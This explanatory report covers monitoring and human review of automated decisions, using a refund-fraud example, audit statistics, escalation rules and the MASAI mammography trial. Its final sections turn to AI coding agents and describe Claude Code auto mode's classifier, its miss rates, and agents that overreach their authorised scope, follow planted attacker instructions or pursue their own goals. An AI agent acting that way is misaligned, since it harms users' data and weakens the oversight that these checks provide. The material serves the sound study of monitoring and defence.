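Some wrong decisions never produce an outcome. Suppose 20 of the retailer's 50 daily mistakes are refusals of valid claims. If one in ten of those customers appeals, staff learn of two of the wrongful refusals and miss the other 18. Similarly, an applicant refused by a lender never gets the chance to repay, so the lender's records contain plenty of evidence about loans it should have refused but almost none about loans it should have made.

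Other outcomes become known too late to prevent much of the harm. The retailer may pay a refund when a customer posts a return, then open the box two weeks later and find it empty. If a new fraud adds 50 such refunds a day at $40 each, the retailer loses $28,000 before it opens the first box. Its records may also understate fraud until then. *Phorecaster365* warns that a forecast can seem accurate only because the sales figures are still incomplete, and the retailer would make the same error if it counted every unopened box as a valid return.

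*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested how a delay in receiving outcomes affects a monitor that signals when precision drops by more than 5%. When outcomes arrived immediately, the monitor signalled soon after the decline began. When they arrived a week late, it signalled later. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never signalled during the simulation.

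Organisations sometimes estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence before the correct answers are known. If the model rates each of 1,000 refunds as 99% likely to be valid, the method expects ten mistakes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that when the link between inputs and correct answers changes, the confidence scores become wrong and the method typically overestimates the model's performance. Customers who have learned to tell a convincing story would receive high scores because the story is convincing.

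Even after outcomes are known, staff may have to work out what an alarm means. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether a model's stated probabilities remain reliable. The monitor can raise an alarm when the model improves as well as when it gets worse, and it may miss a problem that quickly disappears.

A baseline that updates itself can hide a slow decline in the quality of decisions. Suppose the retailer compares each day's grant rate with the average of the previous 30 days, and the true rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day. After a year, the rate has risen from 30% to nearly 33.7%, and the retailer pays about 365 more refunds a day, worth $14,600. But the rate is never more than about 0.16 points above the moving average, far inside the 1.4 points that the daily chart allows. The chart would signal about twice in the year, compared with once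 by chance. If the retailer had kept the original 30% as its baseline, the chart would almost certainly have signaled within three months. The FDA's plans for medical devices compare each new version with the original for a similar reason.

A fixed baseline eventually becomes outdated, for example when the retailer starts selling furniture. Staff should then check that the new level of refunds is correct before replacing the baseline, and keep the old one on record.

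### What random audits can show

Random audits help with all three problems. Each day, software picks a random sample of the system's decisions, whether or not a detector flagged them. A clerk then decides each case again from the full file, preferably without seeing the system's answer first. The sample includes refused customers who never complained. The audit doesn't depend on an appeal or a card dispute, although the clerk may still have to wait for a returned box. The clerk compares each decision with what the retailer should have done, not with last month's average.

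The number of audits depends on what the retailer wants to establish. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that no more than 0.5% of decisions are wrong. If the true error rate were 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors in n audits would be 0.995ⁿ. The retailer needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995) ≈ 598

If the clerks find no errors, 598 audits are enough. If they find one error, the retailer needs 947 audits, and if they find two, it needs 1,258. Doing 598 audits takes about 20 hours at two minutes each. The number would be almost the same for a company that made a million decisions a day, so auditing takes much less work than full review at a large scale.

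A good system can still fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, the chance of at least one error in 598 audits is about 45%. The retailer should therefore plan to audit more than the minimum number of decisions. It also needs a separate sample for each question. Most of its decisions are refusals, but if it wants the same assurance about refusals in each of ten regions, it has to audit at least 5,980 refusals, 598 in each region.

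The calculation also assumes that the clerks notice every error. If they miss half, 598 audits with no reported errors show only that the true rate is probably below 1%. Clerks will presumably miss more errors when they are tired. Two clerks could independently decide some of the same cases to find out how often they disagree.

Random audits measure how many mistakes the system makes, but they find few of those mistakes. At an error rate of 0.5%, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day gets 50 wrong, and auditing 100 of the decisions finds one wrong decision every two days on average. The retailer still needs detectors and appeals to find particular customers it has treated wrongly.

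### Matching audits to the staff available

The staff who carry out audits are often the same people who decide difficult cases. Deng proposes a framework that counts both kinds of work together. A model scores each payment for fraud, approves those with low scores, blocks those with high scores and leaves the rest to analysts. Analysts also audit a random share of all payments, and the results become available after a delay. The model may act alone on a range of scores only if the audits for that range pass this test:

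upper bound on the error rate + (assumed daily rise in errors × average age of the audits in days) ≤ limit

The second part is there because past audits cover only earlier payments. Deng proves that an organisation cannot use past audits and current scores to guarantee today's error rate unless it assumes something about how fast errors can increase.

At the retailer, suppose the limit is 0.5%, the error rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, and the audits are 20 days old on average. The error rate could have risen by 0.2 points since then, so the audits have to show that it was below 0.3%. That takes 998 audits without an error, instead of the 598 needed to show that it was below 0.5%. If the audits were 50 days old on average, the error rate could have risen by the full 0.5 points, so no number of audits would be enough.

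Deng tested the framework on past transactions, starting with the online payments and a limit of 2% fraud among approved payments. On one day, the framework had results from 6,643 earlier audits, of which 85, or about 1.3%, had found fraud. Allowing for chance and for the many score ranges it tested, it calculated an upper bound of 1.906% on the fraud rate. The model automatically approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments, and analysts decided the other 490. Analysts also audited 308 of the automatic approvals, so people reviewed 798 payments in total. About 1.5% of the automatic approvals were fraudulent.

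That calculation assumed no rise in fraud. The audits were 15 days old on average, so assuming a rise of even 0.01 points a day would have brought the total to about 2.06%, and the model could not have approved this range of scores.

More auditing did not always mean more work. With a three-day delay in results, the share of online payments that people reviewed changed with the audit rate as follows:

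| Payments audited | Total share that people reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With too few audits, the evidence supports less automation and more payments go to analysts, but too many audits take up the time that automation saves. Delayed results make this trade-off worse. On the Bitcoin transactions, automation fell from 75% with immediate results to 42% when results took seven periods to arrive.

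Averages can also hide periods when the framework needs far more staff. On the card payments, people reviewed 46% of transactions on average, but in at least one period in twenty they had to review every transaction. An organisation staffed only for the average workload would either build up a queue in those periods or have to let the model act without enough evidence.

The weakest part of the framework is the assumed rise in errors, because current data cannot confirm it. For the online payments, raising this assumption from zero to 0.05 points a day cut automation from 84.4% to 5.4%. Setting it too low is more dangerous. In simulations where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, the framework wrongly allowed automation in up to 4% of trials when the assumption was correct, 61% when it was half the correct value and nearly 100% when it was zero.

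The framework also limits the number of errors but not their cost. Among the card payments the model approved, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions. The retailer would therefore need a separate check for expensive mistakes.

Deng simulated both the audits and the delays, and no analysts took part. The results show how audit rates, delays and workload interact when every audit is correct, but not that a real fraud team would save time or lose less money.

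### What to do when an alarm goes off

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories by what staff watch: how well the system functions, its infrastructure, its interactions with people, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. The charts and audits in the refund case belong almost entirely to the first category.

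Several of the workshop findings match the problems at the retailer. Participants lacked reliable correct answers to compare a system's output with, and were unsure how to set baselines or how large a departure from them should trigger action. Logs were hard to combine because different parts of a system kept them separately. Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to look where data are easy to get. The retailer, for instance, can count its payments within seconds but has to pay clerks to find wrongful refusals.

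Participants pointed to the expense of monitoring, the shortage of qualified staff and the risk to privacy when people inspect detailed records. An audit at the retailer also poses a privacy risk, because a clerk reads letters from customers who expected only a refund.

Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views on monitoring from notes and published papers. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who should do the monitoring, how often, and who had the authority to act on the results. Rao and colleagues did not measure how often monitoring fails, so their report is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how common each problem is.

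Research offers little help with this gap between detecting a problem and acting on it. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of tools for running AI systems responsibly. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The tools rarely connected a warning to a person responsible for responding to it.

The retailer can settle much of this before the first alarm by deciding, for each chart, who responds, how soon, and what happens to payments in the meantime. If the CUSUM chart signals at 3 a.m., for example, the system might keep paying refunds under $50 and hold the rest until the duty manager has read a random sample of 30 recent decisions.

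## Which cases should go to a person?

A review is worth doing if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost. Suppose the retailer's system is about to pay a $200 refund, the most it may pay alone. A careful review takes a clerk eight minutes, which costs $4 at $30 an hour. The retailer should escalate the refund to a clerk when:

chance of error × loss from the error × chance that the clerk catches it > cost of review

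Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of error that justifies a review:

threshold = cost of review ÷ (loss × catch rate)

If a review costs $4 and clerks catch 80% of wrong refunds, a $200 refund is worth reviewing only if it is more than 2.5% likely to be wrong ($4 ÷ ($200 × 0.8)). If clerks catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the threshold rises to about 15%. It is also higher for smaller refunds. With an 80% catch rate, the threshold for a $40 refund is 12.5%.

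The rule therefore sends fewer cases to worse reviewers. This uses the clerks' time sensibly, but it doesn't make the other refunds safe. A $200 refund with a 10% chance of error costs the retailer $20 on average if nobody would notice the mistake. The retailer then has to improve its reviews, stop the system from deciding such cases, or accept the loss.

Clerks also reverse correct decisions. If they do this in 2% of correct cases, and each wrong reversal also costs $200, the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 4.9%.

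The result depends heavily on whose losses the retailer counts. A wrongful refusal costs the customer $200 but saves the retailer money, at least until the customer complains or shops elsewhere. If the retailer counts only its own immediate losses, it will never find a refusal worth reviewing.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, set out an early version of this rule. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best way to balance wrong answers against rejections, which are cases the machine declines to answer. In the usual statement of the rule, the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection. The machine should reject a case unless its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c.

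*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and rejects anything in between. It doesn't need an exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same answer.

For the retailer, a $4 review and a $200 loss make c equal to 0.02, so the system should decide alone only when its chance of error is below 2%. The earlier threshold was 2.5% because it included the chance that the clerk also gets the case wrong, which Chow's rule ignores. Chow's rule also assumes that every review costs the same, but the cost can vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A furniture claim that takes a clerk half an hour to review would need a higher chance of error to be sent to a person than a claim for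 a shirt at the same price.

Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer. The retailer could use one threshold for payments and another for refusals.

Later researchers took the reviewer's abilities into account. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites work from 2019 and 2020 on learning to defer, which trains models to hand over the cases human experts are more likely to get right. Suppose two $200 refunds each have a 10% chance of being wrong, so a rule based only on the system's confidence would treat them the same. In one, a photograph shows the damage clearly, and clerks catch 90% of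 such errors, so a review saves $18 on average. The other rests on a well-forged receipt, and clerks catch only 10% of those, so a review saves $2 on average and costs $4.

A system's difficult cases may also be difficult for people. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson on 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. The retailer should therefore measure how well its clerks decide the escalated cases, instead of assuming that their catch rate on ordinary requests still applies.

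### How much to automate

A system's coverage is the share of cases it decides by itself, and its selective risk is its error rate on those cases (*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, 2025). Sending more cases to a person usually lowers both.

Suppose the retailer's system gets 100 of its 10,000 daily decisions wrong and ranks all of them by risk. The 200 riskiest contain 51 of the mistakes, the next 800 contain 32, the next 2,000 contain 10, and the remaining 7,000 contain 7. The last two columns below show how many mistakes remain after the clerks have finished:

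| Cases clerks read | Decided automatically | Error rate among automatic decisions | Mistakes left if clerks catch 80% | Mistakes left if clerks catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0% | 100 | 100 |
| 200 riskiest | 98% | 0.5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1,000 riskiest | 90% | 0.19% | 34 | 89 |
| 3,000 riskiest | 70% | 0.1% | 26 | 87 |

The error rate among automatic decisions can make a poor arrangement look good. If the retailer escalated 1,000 cases, it could truthfully report an automatic error rate of 0.19% while 89 customers a day still received wrong decisions.

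If every mistake costs $200 and clerks catch 80%, the retailer should escalate only the 1,000 riskiest cases, because the next 2,000 have an error rate of 0.5%, below the 2.5% threshold. If clerks catch 13.6%, only the 200 riskiest are worth escalating. Raising the catch rate on those 200 to 80% would prevent about 34 more mistakes a day, worth $6,800. Sending another 800 cases to clerks with the lower catch rate would prevent about four more a day and cost $3,200.

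A real system may rank its cases much worse than this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) attributes the gap between a real system and an ideal one to several causes, including noise in the cases, a model too limited for the task, and mistakes in the ranking. A more accurate model might not rank its errors any better, so the retailer has to test the ranking separately.

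### When confidence misleads

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Among 1,000 decisions that a calibrated system rates as 98% likely to be correct, about 20 should be wrong. If audits find 60 errors, the true chance of error is 6%, and the system has been deciding $200 refunds that it should have escalated. If a language model writes "98% sure" beneath its decision, that figure is another output of the model, and the retailer should compare it with audited results before using it.

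A score can be right on average and badly wrong for some customers. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 decisions concern customers writing in their first language, and nine are wrong. The other 100 concern customers writing in a second language, and 11 are wrong. The overall error rate is 2%, as the score implies, but the rate for the second group is 11%, and the system escalates none of that group's cases. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, note that developers rarely check calibration across a whole population, let alone within groups.

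Some models are confident because they have learned a misleading clue. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to detect the tube instead. It may then miss the fluid in patients without a tube, and these are the patients who may still need treatment.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

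Conformal prediction is a way to obtain a guarantee without trusting the model's probabilities. Instead of one answer, it produces a list of plausible answers. The retailer could use it as follows:

1. Take 999 past requests that clerks have decided correctly and that engineers did not use to train the model.
2. Record the probability the model gave to the correct answer in each one.
3. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and find the 950th. Suppose it is 0.30.
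4. For each new request, list every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives "pay" 65% and "refuse" 35%, both answers go on the list, and the request goes to a clerk. If it gives them 90% and 10%, only "pay" goes on the list, and the system pays.

The list will contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time, even if the model is poorly calibrated, as long as the old and new requests are like random draws from the same pool.

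More than 5% of automatic decisions can be wrong even when the guarantee holds. Suppose 4,000 of the day's 10,000 requests have both answers on the list. Those lists always include the correct answer, so all 500 permitted misses could fall among the 6,000 requests that the system decides alone, an error rate of 8.3%.

The guarantee is also an average over all requests. If 70% of claims are invalid, the lists could contain the correct answer for 98% of invalid claims but only 88% of valid ones, and the average would still be 95%. A product recall or a new type of fraud can also break the assumption that new requests resemble old ones. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) cites recent work in which the guarantee failed for particular classes after the data shifted.

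### Other reasons to escalate

Low confidence is only one reason to involve a person, and each reason misses different mistakes:

| Reason | Example for refunds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The system rates a claim 60% likely to be valid | Confident mistakes |
| High stakes | A request for $240 | Small mistakes that add up |
| Irreversibility | A payment to an account the retailer cannot recover it from | Refusals that nobody appeals |
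| Novelty | The first claim for a new type of product | Fraud that copies ordinary requests |
| Conflict with a rule | The receipt matches no order | Wrong decisions that break no rule |
| A request by the customer | A refused customer asks for a person | Customers who give up or don't know they can ask |

High stakes and irreversibility affect the loss in the escalation rule. Novelty affects the chance of error, but it needs a separate check because the system's confidence is least reliable on cases unlike its past data. The retailer should escalate any case that a rule requires a person to decide, regardless of the calculation.

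A customer who asks for a person can supply information that the system lacked, such as a photograph of the broken blender. The request may also be a sign that something went wrong. Suppose 40 of the day's 7,000 refusals are wrongful, and 10% of those customers ask for a person, compared with 1% of the others. Clerks would receive about 74 requests, four of them from customers who had been wrongly refused. The error rate among these requests is over 5%, about nine times the rate among all refusals. For a $35 blender, this is still below the threshold of about 14%, so the calculation would not justify a review. The retailer may decide to review the case anyway because it owes the customer a hearing, which the calculation does not include.

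Referring cases for all six reasons can overload the clerks. If each reason applies to a different 2% of requests, clerks receive 1,200 cases a day, or 160 hours of work. The retailer could first set aside time for cases that must go to a person, then use the remaining time for cases where a review prevents the largest expected loss. None of the six reasons covers an inexpensive, familiar request that the system confidently gets wrong, so the retailer still needs random audits.

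### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best experimental evidence on directing people's attention to risky cases comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes an AI-supported trial arm in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists read the images first without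 these marks and then with them.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, then followed up interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group:

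| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI-supported group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups.

The interval-cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the result is weaker than the university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases". The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the whole range falls below that limit, so the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was not much worse.

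Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. But some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and finding such cancers, known as overdiagnosis, also raises sensitivity. The AI-supported group had 68 in situ cancers (early growths that have not spread into surrounding tissue), compared with 45 in the standard group. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

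An earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues shows where radiologists found the cancers among the first 40,000 women in the AI-supported group:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

The escalation rule might send the 30,464 low-risk examinations to a radiologist, even though reading them takes about 100 hours for each cancer found, at the 50 an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. If a reading cost $4, as in the refund example, that would be about $20,000 per cancer, and late detection of a breast cancer can easily do more harm than that. MASAI had no group in which the software alone cleared low-risk women, so it doesn't show what would happen if nobody read their images.

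The trial also can't separate the effects of sorting examinations and marking suspicious areas, because the AI-supported group had both. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to help too, by making radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones. People tend to miss rare targets, so cancers may be easier to find in a list where one examination in 14 shows cancer than in ordinary screening. But the single-reader list had only one cancer in about 1,000 examinations, which could make those cancers easier to miss.

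All the reading took place at one clinic, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and only those 15 could read the single-reader list.

A software update can also change which cases get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, both versions gave the top score to about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer would therefore have had only one reader.

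### Who gets escalated

A single confidence threshold can affect groups of people very differently. In 2020, Jones and colleagues tested image and text models on five datasets, letting each model decline to answer when its confidence was low. Average accuracy rose on every dataset, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less or even got worse.

In one task, the model judged whether one sentence followed from another. When it answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. In another task, identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model declined to answer more cases, because many of its most confident answers about that group were wrong.

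Jones and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training models to be similarly accurate for every group before letting them abstain. But this method requires a group label for each training example, and organisations often lack these labels.

More recent models can have the same problem. Sahoo and colleagues tested three models that match images with text. In one task, the models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, some shown against the wrong background, such as a waterbird on land. With a confidence threshold meant to answer 80% of images, the models answered the least-answered group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than images overall. A different confidence score cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about two points. On a second dataset, that score raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 points and did little or nothing to reduce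 the gap in two of the three models. No confidence score was best for both datasets.

Models sometimes abstain at similar rates across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how pupils will answer questions. With a target abstention rate of 20%, the models abstained for 19% to 22% of pupils of each gender. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% for the younger pupils to 22–29% for the oldest. The paper attributes this difference to how difficult the predictions were, and so does not describe it as unfair.

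Letting a system abstain from deciding some cases can sometimes make it fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Schreuder and Chzhen that a system forced to decide every case cannot always meet certain standards of fairness, such as equal error rates across groups. It also warns that researchers usually check only large groups, so they can miss unequal effects on small ones.

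Escalation may benefit customers if a clerk corrects more mistakes than the system would, but it leaves them worse off if it means a week's wait and a hurried clerk. In lending, Sargeant and colleagues warn that applicants from under-represented groups may more often face slower manual review and the varying judgment of individual loan officers. The officer also can't tell whether an applicant will repay any better than the model can. Organisations could also abuse escalation, according to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, by claiming uncertainty about people they would prefer not to serve.

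The retailer can look for these problems by comparing its regions' escalation rates, error rates among automatic decisions, error rates after a clerk's review, and customer waiting times. Equal escalation rates would not rule out a problem, because clerks might still correct fewer mistakes in one region than in another.

### What reviewers need

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list what makes human oversight effective: expertise, time, information, authority, motivation and a clear division of responsibility. They also say oversight has to be somebody's assigned job, with training for it. Their framework came from a seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, and they have not tested it as a whole.

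At the retailer, 200 escalated cases at eight minutes each take about 27 hours, or most of a working day for four clerks. Each clerk needs the customer's letters and photographs, the order history, and the reason for the escalation. The reason needs to be specific enough for the clerk to know what to check, such as "the photograph may show a different model of blender" rather than only "low confidence."

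The retailer also has to decide when to show the system's proposed answer. Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding uncertain predictions from the reviewer with showing them beside a yellow warning flag. They prefer the flag on legal grounds because the reviewer keeps the information, but acknowledge it may not lead to better decisions. The retailer can avoid this choice by having the clerk record a decision before seeing the system's, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. If the two decisions differ, the clerk looks at the case again.

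The clerk's decision also has to take effect. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an effective gate, which connects the reviewer's decision to whatever carries out the action, from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action still goes ahead. If a clerk rejects a refund but the payment software never receives the rejection, the software will still pay the refund.

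### Keeping the skill to judge hard cases

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can weaken the skills it still relies on. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator of an industrial plant then takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work. But skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has mostly watched a machine may no longer be able to run the plant well. The first generation can rely on what they learned before automation, but their successors never had that experience.

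The retailer's clerks face a similar problem. A new clerk who sees only the 200 riskiest requests a day may never learn how customers usually describe a broken blender. The proposed decision is wrong in about a quarter of those requests, so the clerk may also come to expect mistakes where there are none.

Some evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* studied doctors who had begun to use AI routinely to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared results before and after routine AI use began, so differences between patients or working conditions could explain some of the fall. These doctors had also used AI as an aid, whereas the clerks would stop doing ordinary cases altogether.

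Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. The retailer can give its clerks this practice with little extra work because it needs people to carry out random audits anyway. If the four clerks share 100 audits a day, each decides 25 mostly ordinary requests in about 50 minutes. Together with the escalated cases, that fills a working day of about seven and a half hours.

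Ordinary cases don't give clerks practice with rare problems, so the retailer could also plant errors among the escalated cases and tell clerks afterwards which ones they missed. The results would show how much skill clerks have kept, but collecting enough of them takes time. At five planted errors a week, a clerk needs ten weeks to see 50, and if the clerk catches 40 of those, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Clerks may also learn to recognise the planted cases, and they can't practise on faults that nobody has imagined, a limit Bainbridge noted for simulators.

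Rotation is another possible remedy. Clerks could spend one week in five answering customers directly or deciding all the requests from one small region without the system. Rotation costs more than audits, but it gives clerks practice in gathering facts as well as judging a finished file.

The MASAI radiologists had a form of rotation too. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read with or without AI support, so they spent about half of their sessions on ordinary double reading. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI. Radiologists at a clinic that uses AI for every examination would lose this regular practice without it, and the trial doesn't show how well they would read after several years.

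## How well does this work for AI agents that take actions?

The retailer's refund system can only pay or refuse, and software can check each payment against the $200 limit. An AI agent that writes software can edit files, run commands, install programs and contact other computers, and most of these actions have no amount to limit.

A numerical limit can still help with some actions. If the retailer lets an agent delete no more than 20 files in a session, the agent can't erase a folder of 3,000 customer records. But the number of files is a poor guide to the harm, because the same limit would also stop the agent from clearing out 5,000 temporary files and would let it delete the only copy of an important contract.

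### Why the same command can be safe or destructive

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give an example from routine programming. A developer asks an agent to remove the files left over from the last build and rebuild the program. The agent proposes the same standard command in two projects. In one, the command deletes only the leftover files, but in the other, different build instructions make it delete the source code and its history. A rule based only on the command would treat both cases the same way.

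The same effect can also be right or wrong depending on what someone authorised. An agent should delete a customer's account if the customer asked the retailer to close it, but the same deletion is a serious mistake if the customer asked only to stop the newsletter. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. Each scenario keeps the request, the policy and the effect the same and changes only the evidence of permission, such as who granted it or what it covers.

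People often give agents vague instructions too. A developer who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code) may mean only the branches on their own computer, or also the ones they share with colleagues. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls an agent "overeager" if it tries to help but does more than the user would approve of. An agent may also misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted in something it reads, or pursue a goal of its own.

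AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, according to reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI cited in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026).

### How auto mode divides the work

Auto mode is the automated check that replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions start in this mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. It treats actions in three ways:

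| Kind of action | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that change nothing | Reading a file or searching text | A fixed permission lets them go ahead |
| Edits inside the project | Changing the program's source code | They go ahead, since the developer can review them through version control |
| Everything else | Running a command or fetching a web page | A separate AI model checks them first |

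Users can also add narrow permissions of their own, for example to let the agent run a tool that tidies the layout of code.

The check has two stages. In the first, the model quickly allows or blocks the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the model then reasons through the same action before making a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

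The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. A persuasive explanation could win approval for a bad action, and the results may contain an attacker's instructions. But without this information, if the agent tries to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the model can't check whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

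More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping reviews or interfering with other people's work. A clear request from the user can authorise many of these actions. By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the check should never approve, even if the user asks, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

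When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running without a user to ask, the session ends.

Auto mode therefore combines fixed permissions for the actions with least risk, a ban on a few others, and a model that checks each risky action before it happens. This is closer to reviewing each decision individually than to governing by numerical limits alone. The limits of three and twenty count only blocked attempts, so neither will bring in a person if the check wrongly allows a destructive action.

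### Anthropic's first error rates

Anthropic tested the check on three sets of actions, and its results show what each stage contributes:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' normal use of Claude Code. With both stages, the false-alarm rate was 0.4% and the miss rate on real overreaching actions was 17%. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through.

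Suppose the retailer's developers use agents that take 20,000 actions a day, and 20 of those actions overreach. At these rates, the full check would stop about 17 of the 20 and miss three. It would also block about 80 harmless actions, so only about one block in six would be justified. The first stage alone would miss about one overreaching action a day but block 1,700 harmless ones. False alarms are less disruptive here than in a refund queue, because a blocked agent can usually find another way to do the task without waiting for a person.

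The sample of 52 is small because real overreaching actions are hard to collect. Claude has to attempt something dangerous during real work, and someone has to notice, record and label it. Anthropic took its examples from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

A miss rate of 17% means the check let through about nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Even if the check had caught all 52, the true rate could have been as high as 5.6%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, and the check may be better or worse at catching that.

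In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but mistook something in the conversation for permission. The company tried to correct this by rewording the check's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

Anthropic says the check is a substantial improvement for people who were running the agent with no approvals, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. Its later study of 1,053 testers suggests that few people review that carefully, but the warning still applies to those who do.

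Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples it had studied. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

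### Serious harm in flagged sessions

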